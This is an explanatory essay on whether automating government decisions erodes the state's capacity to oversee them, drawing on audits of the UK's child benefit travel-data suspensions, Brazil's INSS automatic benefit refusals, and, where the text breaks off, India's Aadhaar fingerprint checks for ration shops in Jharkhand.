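# Does automating government weaken its ability to oversee the automation?

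## What it takes to oversee an automated government system

Governments began handing routine decisions to computers in the 1960s. Software now does much of the work of paying benefits, assessing taxes, collecting fines, checking identities and running tenders. Ministers and officials remain legally responsible for the results, so someone in government must know enough to catch the software's mistakes. Automation may drive out the people who can do this. But it may also make oversight easier, since software can keep fuller records than paper offices did and can show auditors patterns that no single caseworker would see.

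The difficulty of catching mistakes depends partly on the type of software. Rule-based automation applies conditions that people wrote in advance, such as ending a payment when a child turns 18. An official who suspects an error can, at least in principle, find the condition and read it. Developers instead fit a learned model to past data, such as thousands of old claims that investigators marked as honest or fraudulent, and it scores new claims on the patterns in that data. Reading the model's code explains little about why one claim scored high, so somebody has to compare the scores with what turned out to be true. Generative AI refers to learned models that produce text, code or other content on request. They can summarise a case file or draft a decision letter, but their errors appear in fluent prose, so checking a summary properly requires going back to the file.

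### One stopped payment

A British case from 2025 involved only a simple match between two databases. The tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), wanted to find people who still claimed child benefit, a payment to some 6.9 million families, after moving abroad. The Home Office, the interior ministry, compared airline records with HMRC's list of claimants and flagged those who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. HMRC immediately stopped their payments and wrote to ask for proof of residence. *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, an article from the investigative news site The Detail, describes a father who took a five-day family holiday in Vienna in 2023, flying out of Heathrow and back into it. HMRC wrote to him that it had no record of his return.

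An official who wants to correct a wrongly cut benefit has to notice the error, explain it, reverse it and prevent it from happening to other families. Errors were hard to notice because a wrong match looked like a right one. Airline data record an intention to travel, so a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate was recorded as having left the country, as reported in The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. According to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the UK's independent public auditor, the scale of the problem became clear only in mid-October, two months in, as claimants rang to complain and the press reported their cases.

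Explaining the errors took people who understood both the data and the claimants. For example, families in Northern Ireland often fly home through Dublin, where the Home Office has no access to passenger data. Explaining the errors also took good records, and HMRC's were unreliable. In January 2026 its head told a parliamentary committee that at least 71% of the suspensions had been wrong, but in March he revised the figure down to around 60%.

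Reversing the mistaken suspensions required staff with the time and authority to decide cases. HMRC let claimants confirm their residence by telephone, without documents, and restored some payments automatically. It had closed 76% of the eligible families' cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. To prevent a repeat, it had to change its procedure. Since March 2026 it has checked payroll records before contacting anyone and given families a month to reply before suspending a payment.

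Oversight capacity is a state's ability to detect, explain and correct errors in a system it runs. It requires access to records, staff time, authority, and both programme and technical knowledge. Programme knowledge is knowing the rules, claimants and usual exceptions of a public programme. Technical knowledge is knowing how the software and its data work, well enough to test and change them. Hollowing out is a lasting loss of oversight capacity inside a government that remains formally responsible.

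Staff knowledge of the programme made a large difference at HMRC. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff looked up flagged claimants in the payroll tax system and dropped 12% of the matches because the person still had a job in Britain. HMRC could not get those staff for the full rollout and used temporary staff instead. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and postponed it until after the payment had stopped. Meanwhile, the Home Office had widened its search from the past year to the past five. HMRC confirmed 54% of the matches it investigated as ineligible in the pilot and 38% in the rollout, although it attributes the drop to its decision to accept confirmation by telephone.

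### How automation could wear oversight down

Experienced staff may leave once software does most of their work, taking their programme knowledge with them. Those who stay may lose skills they no longer practise (deskilling) or accept the machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). Researchers have measured both effects in experiments. An outside supplier may be the only party able to explain, repair or change the system (vendor dependence). Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, points out that a government cannot shift its public responsibility onto vendors, so a government that depends on one must still answer for decisions it may be unable to explain. Errors may also go unnoticed because officials no longer look at ordinary cases.

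That last change has a long history, which *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces through two Dutch agencies. The officials who once awarded student grants mostly knew the students, and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. They decided each case on its merits or on their own prejudices, so a girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and automating each step forced the agency to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s an official could do little but accept or reject the computer's proposal. After a 1986 law set out the whole assessment in detail, clerks typed in the forms, the computer produced the decision, and a person considered the case only if the student formally objected. Traffic fines were automated in a similar way in 1990, and the new law ended prosecutors'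 power to reduce a fine if the driver proved that a road sign was missing.

Bovens and Zouridis argued that when automation replaced caseworkers, their discretion, the freedom to choose within the rules, moved to the system designers, lawyers and IT experts who turn a statute into a decision tree and have to settle what its vague terms mean. The administrative court rejected one such choice, about students' travel expenses. A designer's misreading affects every file, not just those handled by one caseworker. Bovens and Zouridis saw gains as well as losses in the change, since it removed much favouritism and arbitrary treatment. They thought it suited laws with an if/then structure far better than laws that tell an official to weigh interests.

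Rules written into software can also be hard to read. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes Dutch child benefit and income tax systems in which decision rules had accumulated over many years, until even IT experts could not separate them from the surrounding process. Civil servants saw only the cases that the system set aside. Mistakes were also hard to undo. When an agency withdrew a decision it had recorded as a code, nobody could delete the code. Staff could only attach a note that it was wrong, and other agencies based their own decisions on the same data.

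*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic analysis, from industrial psychology, of people who supervise machines. Bainbridge observed that designers who distrust human operators automate every task they can and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators must watch the machine and take over when it fails. But manual skill fades without use, and operators learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result. They have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice. Monitoring is also hard, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep looking for rare events for more than about half an hour, and nobody can follow in real time a computer that weighs more factors faster than people do.

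Bainbridge also noted that the automated plants of that period still relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and was concerned that later generations would not have those skills. The most successful systems, which need human intervention least often, may therefore need the most spending on training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend heavily on technology, finds that the machines have become faster and more reliable but the ironies remain.

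Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to a benefits office. Bainbridge wrote about process plants and flight decks, where operators may have only seconds or minutes to respond to a failure. A caseworker usually has days, and can check the file or call the claimant. Bainbridge also allowed that operators who deal with frequent alarms keep in practice, and an office that receives a steady stream of rejected cases is in much the same position. But its staff may no longer regularly see normal claims, and seeing those is how they would recognise an odd one.

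### How automation could build oversight up

Software can log every input and outcome, which lets auditors test all of an agency's decisions instead of a sample of paper files. Agencies that automate also hire engineers and data analysts, who bring technical knowledge the agencies lacked. If software handles the easy cases, staff have more time for the difficult ones. This could free a great deal of time. In the Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues described, computers decided 77% of child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of 11 million yearly tax returns. The budget determines whether staff spend the freed time on difficult cases or the finance ministry takes the savings.

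The travel data also helped HMRC find about 9,600 ineligible claimants. Its older checks did not reliably find claimants who had moved abroad.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) makes a much larger claim for AI, focusing on the United States. Government needs experts to handle complicated problems, but expertise makes its decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to follow. American law has responded by adding procedure. One revision of a single air-pollution limit took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page preamble. Caputo thinks that general-purpose AI could make such records far easier to question, so that a judge or a congressional committee could find the assumptions behind a decision. Caputo calls this quality "scrutability" and treats it as a precondition of accountability, not a substitute for it. The paper's proposed legal changes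 include a dossier on the purpose, testing and versions of each model an agency uses, and a test for when updating a model amounts to changing the rule it applies.

Bovens and Zouridis had asked for related measures two decades earlier: published decision trees, reviews of government IT by the national audit office, and hardship clauses that let a person depart from the program. Caputo's proposal has no measurements to support it yet. Caputo also acknowledges that American agencies report more than 3,600 uses of AI while the government is cutting its expert workforce. This complicates the proposal, because someone still has to know what to look for in the record and whether the results make sense.

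### Where the next experts would train

The hopeful view usually rests on a picture of an agency as layers, with codified work at the bottom and judgement at the top. Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, put that picture into equations. With R for routine staff, E for experts and A for the amount of AI, their two layers come to this:

- routine work done = a·R + b·A, up to the amount of routine work there is
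- expert work done = c·E·(1 + s·A)

In the routine layer, the output of AI and clerks adds together, so either can replace the other. Once all the work is getting done, each extra unit of AI displaces b/a clerks, where b is the output of a unit of AI and a is the output of a clerk. In the expert layer, AI multiplies what each expert achieves, which gives the agency a reason to hire more experts. If job protection keeps the number of clerks, R, from falling, only the number of experts adjusts.

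The supporting evidence comes from US federal staffing between 2019 and 2024. Pieroni and Rossello Roig gave each agency an exposure score, the average of fixed ratings of how much AI could affect each occupation. When an agency's score rose by one standard deviation in a quarter, its share of routine staff fell by about 1.4 percentage points and its share of experts rose by 1.5. Since the ratings never change, an agency's score can change only when its mix of staff does. The results are consistent with the model but hardly test it, because the regressions relate one aspect of staffing to another and include no data on whether any agency used AI, a limit the two researchers acknowledge.

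The equations also leave out how people become experts. They treat R and E as separate quantities, so a director can increase E by hiring. In practice, some programme knowledge probably starts in routine work, such as handling a few thousand ordinary claims. There is a hint of this in the staffing data, where the link between exposure and expert jobs is stronger when "expert" means a professional with at least ten years' service, and outside hires don't have ten years in the agency.

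Pieroni and Rossello Roig suggest that governments protect the workers who do essential oversight and let other job guarantees shrink as AI projects succeed. If Bainbridge is right, those workers will start to lose practice once the projects succeed. Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for a short time in each shift or train on simulators. A benefits agency could similarly have staff decide a random sample of claims by hand, which would also give it an independent estimate of the software's error rate.

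### Few recorded failures, and a few famous ones

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) expects that if automation weakens oversight, fewer failures will become public rather than more. The title refers to imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide, but the ministers and courtiers who sorted and drafted their papers gained the practical power. Niu suggests that AI systems that filter evidence and write drafts could gain the same kind of power.

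Niu tested this idea with data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, a total of 80 country-years. The study examined whether a country's score on a United Nations index of online public services predicted whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures drawn from media and investigative reports, had any entry for that country the following year. Niu compared each country with itself over time so that lasting national differences would not distort the result. Higher scores were associated with a lower chance of any recorded incident. The coefficient was −1.0, with a standard error of 0.5. If the index runs on its usual scale from 0 to 1, an increase of 0.1 is associated with a chance about ten percentage points lower. The result is statistically significant at the 10% level but narrowly misses the 5% level. A second method gave a result significant at the 5% level,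 but it used only six countries. Among country-years with at least one incident, the index did not predict the number of incidents per head.

Niu gives two readings. A capable administration may find and repair its errors before anyone outside needs to complain. Or it may absorb the complaints while the harm continues, as Niu believes happened before the welfare scandals in Australia and the Netherlands, both highly digitised states. The public record looks the same in either case. The database also covers AI failures of every kind, including those of private companies, and a ministry's online services have little bearing on many of them. Internal evidence would better distinguish the readings: the errors that staff logged, the share of appeals that succeeded, and a random sample of closed cases that experienced officials decide again. If the sample contained many errors and the log contained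 few, the administration was missing its failures.

Arguments from famous failures have a similar problem. Xavier, citing work by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, notes that media reports are an incomplete measure of harm, though useful as an early warning. A scandal emerges only if claimants complain and journalists or auditors can obtain documents, so a country with strong oversight may well have more scandals than one with little. Scale also affects whether problems are noticed. In its 2024 pilot, HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 claimants and found 61% of the cases ineligible, so it had stopped payments to about 1,400 families without confirming any fault. The problems became public only in autumn 2025, when the scheme was more than six times as large.

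Even a full list of scandals would lack a comparison group. If eight of ten scandals had followed staff cuts, this would not be evidence that the cuts contributed unless agencies that automated without a scandal had cut staff less often. If eighty of a hundred such agencies had also cut staff, the rates would be the same.

To blame automation for hollowing out an agency, one also has to rule out that the agency was always weak, or that a shrinking budget would have had the same effect without any software. The explanations predict different things:

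| Explanation | Before the software | Comparable offices that stayed manual | When money and posts return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation hollowed the agency out | Staff could explain and correct decisions | Keep their capacity | Capacity returns slowly or not at all |
| The agency was already weak | Errors were common and lasted | Are weak too | Improvement depends on building skills it never had |
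| Budget cuts did the damage | Staff could explain and correct decisions | Decline as well | Capacity recovers as experienced people come back |

Real cases mix budget cuts with automation. Governments often buy software to cut posts, and if the business case counted the salaries as savings, the budget cut and the automation were one decision. It helps to know whether staff left before or after the system arrived.

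Assessing a single case requires knowing who could do the job before, what the software took over, who held the knowledge afterwards, how errors came to light, and who could correct them and how fast. At HMRC, experienced staff had carried out the payroll check in the pilot. The data match took over the search for suspicious claims. HMRC still had people with the knowledge to judge those claims, but they were not on the rollout team. Claimants and journalists brought the errors to light, and HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks of the trouble starting. This suggests poor staffing and weak management of a new scheme, with little sign of a lasting loss of expertise.

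## Brazil: automatic decisions on social security claims

Brazil's social security institute, the Instituto Nacional do Seguro Social (INSS), pays pensions, maternity pay and several other benefits. In 2022 it made 10.3 million decisions on claims. People used to file at a branch office, where staff sorted and checked the claim on the spot. In 2017 INSS began to move claims online, and most of that checking stopped. People now file through Meu INSS ("My INSS"), a website and app, or through a telephone line that contractors answer. In September 2017 INSS also began using software alone to decide some claims for urban old-age pensions, and within eight months it had added maternity pay and a second type of pension.

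The federal comptroller, the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), audits the executive branch and is itself part of it. According to CGU's *Relatório de Avaliação* (2023), INSS did not plan this automation or identify its risks beforehand. The automation grew out of two earlier changes. Claims had become electronic, and INSS had started to accept entries in the CNIS, a national register of jobs and contributions, in place of paper proof.

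### How the software decides a claim

When a claim arrives, the intake system compares the claimant's answers with government databases and attaches flags to the claim. INSS calls these flags *divergências* ("discrepancies"), although many simply describe the claim. One flag marks claimants who request a means-tested benefit but do not appear in the Cadastro Único, the national register of low-income households. INSS had defined 110 flags by August 2022.

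A "scenario" is a combination of flags, answers and attached documents, and INSS staff assign an action to each one. A tool called Workflow compares every new claim with the stored scenarios. If one matches, Workflow sends the claim to the benefit systems for a decision, asks the claimant for more documents, or refuses the claim outright. In April 2023 INSS had 715 scenarios, of which 455 had matched at least one claim. The most common scenarios led to a request for documents, after which a caseworker was supposed to take over. The software checks only whether there is a file in a given field, such as the one for proof of a partnership, and does not read the file.

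This automation is rule-based. A learned model supports it by grouping pending claims by similarity to find ones that a new scenario could handle, as INSS's internal auditors describe in *Automação da Análise dos Requerimentos de Benefícios* (2026).

INSS relies on Dataprev, the technology company that built the system, and has to wait its turn for Dataprev's work even though the government owns the company. In 2020 CGU recommended that files on automatic grants show the reasons and evidence for the decision, as files on manual grants did. CGU later found that the recommendation had been only partly carried out because Dataprev had not finished the work.

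### Four times as many refusals

CGU counted decisions on five types of benefit: two pensions, urban maternity pay, and payments to disabled and to elderly people on low incomes.

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic grants | 285,989 | 455,829 |
| Automatic refusals | 204,275 | 869,558 |
| All automatic decisions | 490,264 | 1,325,387 |
| Manual grants | 1,713,991 | 2,003,675 |
| Manual refusals | 1,929,521 | 2,076,402 |
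| All manual decisions | 3,643,512 | 4,080,077 |

The software refused 41% of the claims it decided in 2021 and 65% in 2022, while the caseworkers' refusal rate fell from 53% to 50%. CGU thought the software might now be issuing some refusals that staff would have issued anyway, which would make part of the shift harmless. But caseworkers still decided about 437,000 more claims by hand in 2022 than in 2021.

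CGU was also concerned about appeals. Automatic refusals made in 2021 led to 10,915 appeals and those made in 2022 led to 50,464, but the share appealed rose only from 5.3% to 5.8%. For manual refusals, it was about 7% in both years. The 2022 rate is probably a little low, because CGU extracted the data in February 2023, when people refused late in the year had had little time to appeal. A low appeal rate is also weak evidence that the refusals were right, because many people who lose a claim file a new one instead.

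### One question about maternity leave

Under Brazilian law, only a parent who stops working can receive maternity benefit. In August 2022 INSS switched on a scenario that tested this with a single question on the claim form, which asked whether there had been an *afastamento* from paid work since the leave began. Anyone who answered no was immediately refused.

CGU pointed out that *afastamento* can mean leaving a job for good or being away from it for a while, so a woman who intended to return to work after a few months could answer no in good faith. Refusals on this ground rose from 7,064 in 2021 to 60,379 in 2022, of which the software issued 51,883. They made up 1% to 2% of each month's maternity pay refusals before the change and 21.7% by October.

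Caseworkers had refused fewer than a thousand claims a month for this reason. CGU suggested that such refusals had been difficult because caseworkers needed evidence that the claimant had kept working, and that one ambiguous question had replaced that evidence. CGU did not estimate how many of the automatic refusals were wrong, and some of the claimants presumably had kept working. Claimants appealed 8.4% of these refusals, a higher rate than usual.

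Unlike the Dutch designers whom Bovens and Zouridis described, INSS's designers did not decide what the vague term meant. They left it on the form, and each claimant had to interpret it without a counter clerk who could explain the question.

The records that automation produces also helped to expose the problem. INSS's database recorded the reason for each refusal, the month, and whether software or a person had issued it, so the auditors could see the jump as soon as they sorted the refusals. INSS staff had access to the same data.

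### Jobs that looked open

The Benefício de Prestação Continuada (BPC) supports disabled people and elderly people on low incomes. The law suspends it when a disabled recipient starts paid work. In July 2021 the software began to refuse claims from disabled people whose records showed an "open" job. It refused about 2,200 claims a month for this reason in the second half of 2021. In 2022 it refused 120,220, more than 10,000 a month.

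The records did not reliably show who was working. The CNIS often lists old jobs with no end date, so a person who stopped work years ago can still appear to be employed. INSS also counted any paid work, however informal, that people had declared when they signed up to the Cadastro Único, which they had to do to claim.

On 30 December 2022 INSS and two ministries issued an ordinance that ended the second practice. INSS could still count declared earnings as part of household income, but it could no longer refuse someone merely for having declared paid work. In January 2023 INSS issued 112 refusals on the open-job ground, 28 of them by software. The size of the drop suggests that declared work had caused nearly all the earlier refusals, and that old jobs without an end date had caused only a few.

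The government took about a year and a half to decide to change the rule, and the correction took effect within weeks of that decision. CGU noted that people who had already lost their claims had to file again and rejoin the queue, appeal, or go to court. They had little information to work with, because the decision on their claim mentioned an open job without identifying it, and the file included no copy of the job record. Some of the 120,220 did have jobs that disqualified them, but nobody has published an estimate of how many did not.

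### What counts as following the law

INSS and the auditors disagreed about another rule. If a BPC claimant had not answered a request for documents 35 days after INSS sent it, a deadline tool refused the claim and cancelled any medical or social assessment already booked. The tool refused an average of 342 disability claims a month from January to July 2022, and 9,019 a month from August to December.

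When a claimant missed the deadline, INSS's general instructions let staff either decide the claim on the information already in the file or close it as abandoned after 75 days. CGU argued that the tool did neither. INSS replied that 35 days allowed five for the notice to arrive and the required 30 for an answer, and that the 75-day rule covered only special cases, such as a representative who had not proved their authority to act. INSS asked CGU to drop the point, but CGU kept it in softer wording, asking INSS to reassess whether the rules conflicted.

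The pension rule was more careful. The software counted every period of work in the register, plus any the claimant had entered, as valid, and refused the claim only if the total still fell short. It refused about 241,600 claims this way in 2022. CGU accepted the reasoning but found that when a claim was refused automatically, nobody examined the claimant's requests to correct the register, although INSS's instructions require this. CGU suggested that the software create a task for a caseworker in these cases.

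### Twelve people

CGU found that in October 2022 two career civil servants worked directly on automatic decisions, and one person headed each of the two coordination units above them. Another eight people in neighbouring teams maintained the systems, specified rules or dealt with Dataprev. In total, twelve people were involved, in an agency that had 19,510 employees in April 2023.

The automatic decisions of 2022 came to about 110,000 for each of the twelve, or roughly 500 per working day, and more than 660,000 for each of the two who worked on them directly. Manual decisions came to about 209 for each employee of the whole agency, though many employees did other work.

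The software made the decisions and the staff looked after the rules, so these figures do not describe a caseload. A small team can oversee a million decisions if it tests the rules and samples the results. INSS tested scenarios before switching them on, but nobody checked the quality of the resulting decisions. The only working indicator was the share of claims the software completed, which INSS wanted to raise to 50% by the end of 2023.

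Staff anywhere in the agency could report errors on a feedback form. Between January and October 2022 they sent 348 reports about requests for documents that claimants had already submitted, miscounted contributions and, in one kind of case, a calculation that ignored a court order. One employee read the reports, at no fixed interval, and the auditors could not tell from the spreadsheet whether anyone had fixed the problems. A dashboard showed in real time which scenarios were active and how often they matched, and one employee used it regularly.

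INSS had enough supervisors to check a sample of its automatic refusals. Under an existing programme, Supertec, supervisors re-examined a sample of caseworkers' decisions. According to an audit by Brazil's supreme audit institution, the Tribunal de Contas da União (TCU), about 35 supervisors together completed 469 reviews a month in 2021 and early 2022. At that pace they could have reviewed 1,000 automatic refusals in a little over two months. A random sample of that size would have estimated the error rate to within about two percentage points if the true rate was near 11%. INSS told CGU that it would first have to extend Supertec to automatic decisions and update the review form, which it had designed for manual ones.

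Managers knew they were short of people. In March 2022 the benefits directorate asked for 30 additional supervisory posts. It received 12, and two of them went to the automation unit. INSS also struggled to recruit, because the work required detailed knowledge of many parts of the agency and the posts did not attract people who had it. CGU warned that so few people understood the system that losing one or two of them could put it at risk.

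The small team also decided alone how much risk to take. No senior body approved scenarios that could lead to refusals for tens of thousands of people, and INSS had no effective channel to the public defenders who take these cases to court. CGU thought consulting the defenders would slow the work but make the rules sounder.

### Caseworkers made mistakes too

Human reviewers also got many claims wrong. In a later TCU audit, reported by the news agency Folhapress, auditors found that 13.2% of the manual refusals they examined from 2023 were wrongful, compared with 10.94% of the automatic refusals from January to May 2024. The minister in charge of the case, Aroldo Cedraz, said the volume of errors exceeded the acceptable maximum.

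These figures are not directly comparable, although they appear to favour the software. They come from different periods and cover different claims. The software takes the simpler cases and passes those with complicated documents to staff, and TCU itself expected automation to leave caseworkers with a larger share of difficult cases. Staff who got 13% of hard cases wrong might have made fewer mistakes than the software on the easy ones.

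TCU also left out disability and sickness benefits and assistance payments such as BPC, because the audit team was short of staff and time. In 2022, BPC claims from disabled people made up 454,266 of the 869,558 automatic refusals that CGU counted, more than half. The 10.94% therefore does not cover the benefit to which the open-job rule had applied. A further 28.64% of the automatic refusals in TCU's sample contained inconsistencies that could have led to a wrong decision.

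The manual figure may also be a low standard for comparison. Caseworkers' pay was tied to productivity targets, and TCU concluded that they felt speed was valued far more than quality. In its survey, 73% agreed that the volume of work had made it harder to keep up with changes in the law, and 40% said they usually worked beyond their hours to meet the targets. When they needed a technical answer, many asked colleagues in a WhatsApp group because it was faster than the official channel.

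Both error rates matter to claimants, who usually have to get the mistake corrected themselves. Folhapress reports that 27% of the refused claims in TCU's sample succeeded on review, 13% in court and 37% only after the person filed again. These percentages presumably refer to the wrongly refused claims, since they add up to far more than either error rate. TCU also found that some decisions were not recorded in INSS's task-management system. Correio da Manhã (2025) reported that TCU gave the institute 180 days, until September 2025, to stop granting or refusing benefits without such a record.

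### Wrong answers to unclear questions

INSS's internal auditors examined automatic decisions again, this time on claims from the first half of 2025. The software completed 543,419 claims for the six types of benefit the audit covered and refused 280,231 of them. Of the 261 refusals the auditors examined in detail, 110 (42%) resulted from an answer on the form that conflicted with the claimant's own documents or with the register.

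INSS's auditors attributed this mainly to the form. One person applied for a survivor's pension on behalf of an 11-year-old whose parent had died. The form asked whether the applicant was a representative and then, whatever the answer, "What is your relationship with the deceased?" The representative gave their own relationship, and the software rejected the claim. The auditors noted that in such cases the software would have handled the claim correctly only if the person had given a false answer. Another form asked whether the claimant was an "emancipated" child, a legal term for a minor with adult rights. Someone answered yes for a one-year-old, and the software accepted the answer.

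The 42% does not measure wrongful exclusion, because some of these people were not entitled to the benefit, and a better answer might have led to a request for documents, a manual review or a grant. Of the 261 in the whole sample, 15 had later won the benefit by filing again, all after a decision by a caseworker. The sample also gave heavy weight to two small but error-prone benefits, survivors' pensions and payments to prisoners' families, which contributed 81 of the 110 cases, so the rate for all automatic refusals could be well below 42%.

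INSS had kept the maternity question but reworded it to ask whether the person had "stayed without working" since the birth. This is clearer, but answering no still led to an immediate refusal with no check against the register. INSS refused two women in the sample this way although the register showed that they were off work. One filed again and a caseworker granted the benefit. The other had not been insured at the time, so INSS was right to refuse her claim but gave the wrong reason.

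Some letters also misled people by saying that their documents did not prove a partnership, when the software had not examined any documents. Of the 261 files, 241 lacked records that INSS's rules required. In 2023, however, CGU had found that all 65 refusals it sampled clearly stated the reason.

Seventy-eight of the 261 people had filed again, one of them ten times in six months. Automation was supposed to shorten the queue, but INSS was not measuring how many claims automation added.

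### Farmers and fishers

Small farmers, artisanal fishers and others who live from the land can qualify for a rural pension or maternity pay by declaring the years they worked. The software checks the declaration against government databases. If the databases neither confirm nor contradict the declared period, INSS's rules require an employee to examine it and, if necessary, ask for documents.

INSS's auditors found nine claims in which the software refused people with unconfirmed periods without asking them for anything or passing the claim to a caseworker. In two of these claims, the unconfirmed years would have been enough for a pension. One of these two claimants had declared farm work since 1985, but the software confirmed only 2005 to 2013. The branch of INSS responsible for insurance records agreed that the automation appeared to break the agency's rules.

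The matching could also make mistakes in the claimant's favour. In some cases the software accepted years of declared farm work because it found the person in the fishing register. The declaration was hard to complete because it asked for details such as the dimensions of a boat and used the acronyms of two taxes without explaining them.

### Pensions that come out too low

A grant can also be wrong if the amount is too small. The auditors compared 60 automatically granted pensions with the estimates that Meu INSS had shown the claimants, and 29 of the pensions were lower. In the case with the largest gap, the estimate was R$5,776 a month and the award was R$2,539. The estimate counted every period in the register, including doubtful ones, but the award counted only periods without a problem. The claimant was not asked to clear up the doubtful periods first.

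TCU took up the same fault in June 2026. According to JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026), a summary of ruling 1498/2026, the court found that the design favoured speed over giving people the best benefit they were entitled to. It ordered INSS to pay the undisputed amount and to formally notify claimants of any problem that could increase that amount once resolved. INSS has 180 days to comply, until early December 2026 if the period runs from the date of the ruling.

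In the ruling, TCU also found that the share of benefits granted automatically had levelled off around the 50% target, with large differences between towns and types of benefit. Waiting times had not fallen as much as planned. TCU put this down partly to old systems, including a 1990s benefit program called Prisma, and partly to staff shortages and competing demands for technical work. INSS finished moving to newer platforms in 2026, and TCU asked it and Dataprev to check whether the move had solved the problems.

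### Did INSS lose its experts?

The available figures show little sign that INSS caseworkers became worse at deciding claims as the software took over, as they should have if automation had weakened the agency. In Supertec's random reviews from 2021, which TCU published, supervisors checked 1,979 refusals that caseworkers had issued between December 2020 and May 2021 and overturned 253 of them, or 12.8%. The rate for 2023, after automatic decisions had multiplied, was close to that at 13.2%, although the two reviews used different methods and covered different benefits.

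Supervision was already weak before that growth. In 2021, about 57% of the staff who completed claims had none of their work reviewed, and the rest had fewer than two claims reviewed on average. No claim decided between June and December 2021 was randomly sampled for review. TCU concluded that INSS had put off quality control because it would have slowed the effort to shorten the queues. Some automation dates from 2017, so 2021 is not a perfect baseline, but software made only about 12% of the decisions that CGU counted that year.

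This looks more like a long-standing weakness in the agency than a loss of expertise caused by automation. The move online did remove one source of programme knowledge, the staff who looked over claims at the counter, and this probably explains some of the confused answers on the forms. Neither CGU nor INSS's auditors counted how many experienced caseworkers had left or why, so their reports cannot separate the effect of automation from that of retirements and hiring freezes. Yearly figures on departures, by reason and by type of benefit, would help show whether expertise fell faster where the software took over more of the work.

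Technical knowledge was limited from the start. When INSS's auditors asked in 2025 for a description of the scenarios behind the six types of benefit, they found that no complete description existed. A database listed 623 scenarios, 536 of them active, but gave only their codes and names, not the answers and flags that triggered them.

In March 2025, INSS started a pilot to check the quality of automatic decisions. The pilot was due to last 90 days, with a possible extension, but had produced no results by the time the auditors finished. They concluded that INSS's monitoring did not help to improve the automation, and gave INSS 180 days to carry out twelve recommendations. The technology directorate replied that it had not had time to analyse the auditors' sample in depth.

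The INSS audit of January 2026 gives no headcount, so it is unknown whether the team of twelve has grown. Five months later, TCU still listed staff shortages among the reasons for slow progress.

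## India: fingerprint checks for food rations

From 2016, poor families in the eastern Indian state of Jharkhand had to scan a finger at the shop to prove who they were when they bought subsidised grain. Unlike the INSS change in Brazil, this did not alter how the state decided who was entitled to the benefit.

The check relies on Aadhaar, a 12-digit identity number for residents of India. To get one, a person gives ten fingerprints, two iris scans, a photograph, and details such as name, date of birth and address. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), a central government agency, stores the data and compares each applicant with everyone already enrolled, so that nobody receives two numbers. It issued the first number in September 2010 and had issued 1.29 billion by March 2021. When a welfare office or shop sends it a number and a fingerprint, UIDAI replies yes or no to whether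 they match.

In September 2018 the Supreme Court allowed the government to require Aadhaar for welfare benefits. It also held that no deserving person should lose a benefit because the check failed, and that officials should have other ways to establish identity. By then Jharkhand had run its reform for two years.

### Buying a month's rice

The Public Distribution System, India's largest welfare programme, sells grain through more than 527,000 ration shops. Eligible households can buy 5 kg per member each month at 10% to 20% of the market price. Dealers can make a large profit by selling that grain on the open market, so the programme has long had a problem with leakage, the loss of grain that the state pays for but entitled households never receive. The economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera estimated that 44% of Jharkhand's grain leaked in 2011–12.

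Before the reform, anyone listed on a household's ration card could collect its grain, and neighbours sometimes did so too. Dealers recorded sales on the card and in a ledger, which officials rarely checked. Every month the state sent each shop enough grain for all its registered customers, however much the dealer had handed out the month before. As a result, the state knew almost nothing about who had collected their grain, although the dealers did.

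Under the new system, a household had to link at least one member's Aadhaar number to its ration card, at a special camp or a government office. At the shop, the dealer typed the card number into an electronic machine, which listed the members with linked numbers. The dealer selected the buyer, who put a finger on the scanner, and the machine sent the print to UIDAI for matching. After three failures, the buyer could ask for a one-time password by text message. Jharkhand had only 40 telephone connections per 100 rural residents, the fewest of 19 major states, so this fallback probably helped few of the poorest buyers. About 15% of shops had offline machines, which stored the fingerprint and uploaded it later without checking it at the time of sale.

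The machine also recorded how much grain the dealer sold, and in July 2017 the state began using these records to cut shipments, a step called reconciliation. Officials calculated how much grain a shop needed for its customers, subtracted what the dealer should still have in stock, and sent the difference.

Suppose a shop receives 100 kg a month and its customers collect 85 kg. After eight months, according to the records, the dealer has 120 kg in the storeroom. The state sends nothing in the ninth month, and the dealer sells 85 kg from stock, which leaves 35 kg. The state sends 65 kg the next month and 85 kg a month from then on. It saves 15 kg a month, and the customers notice no change. But if the dealer has already sold the 120 kg on the open market, customers get no grain in the ninth month.

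### The fingerprint check on its own

Jharkhand's government let researchers randomise the order in which areas received the machines. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) reports the results. The experiment covered 132 blocks, sub-districts of about 96,000 people each. Dealers in 87 blocks received machines from August 2016, and dealers in the other 45 in April and May 2017. The sample represented 15.1 million beneficiaries in 17 of the state's 24 districts. The researchers compared official records of the grain sent to shops with what a panel of about 3,800 households reported receiving in four rounds of interviews.

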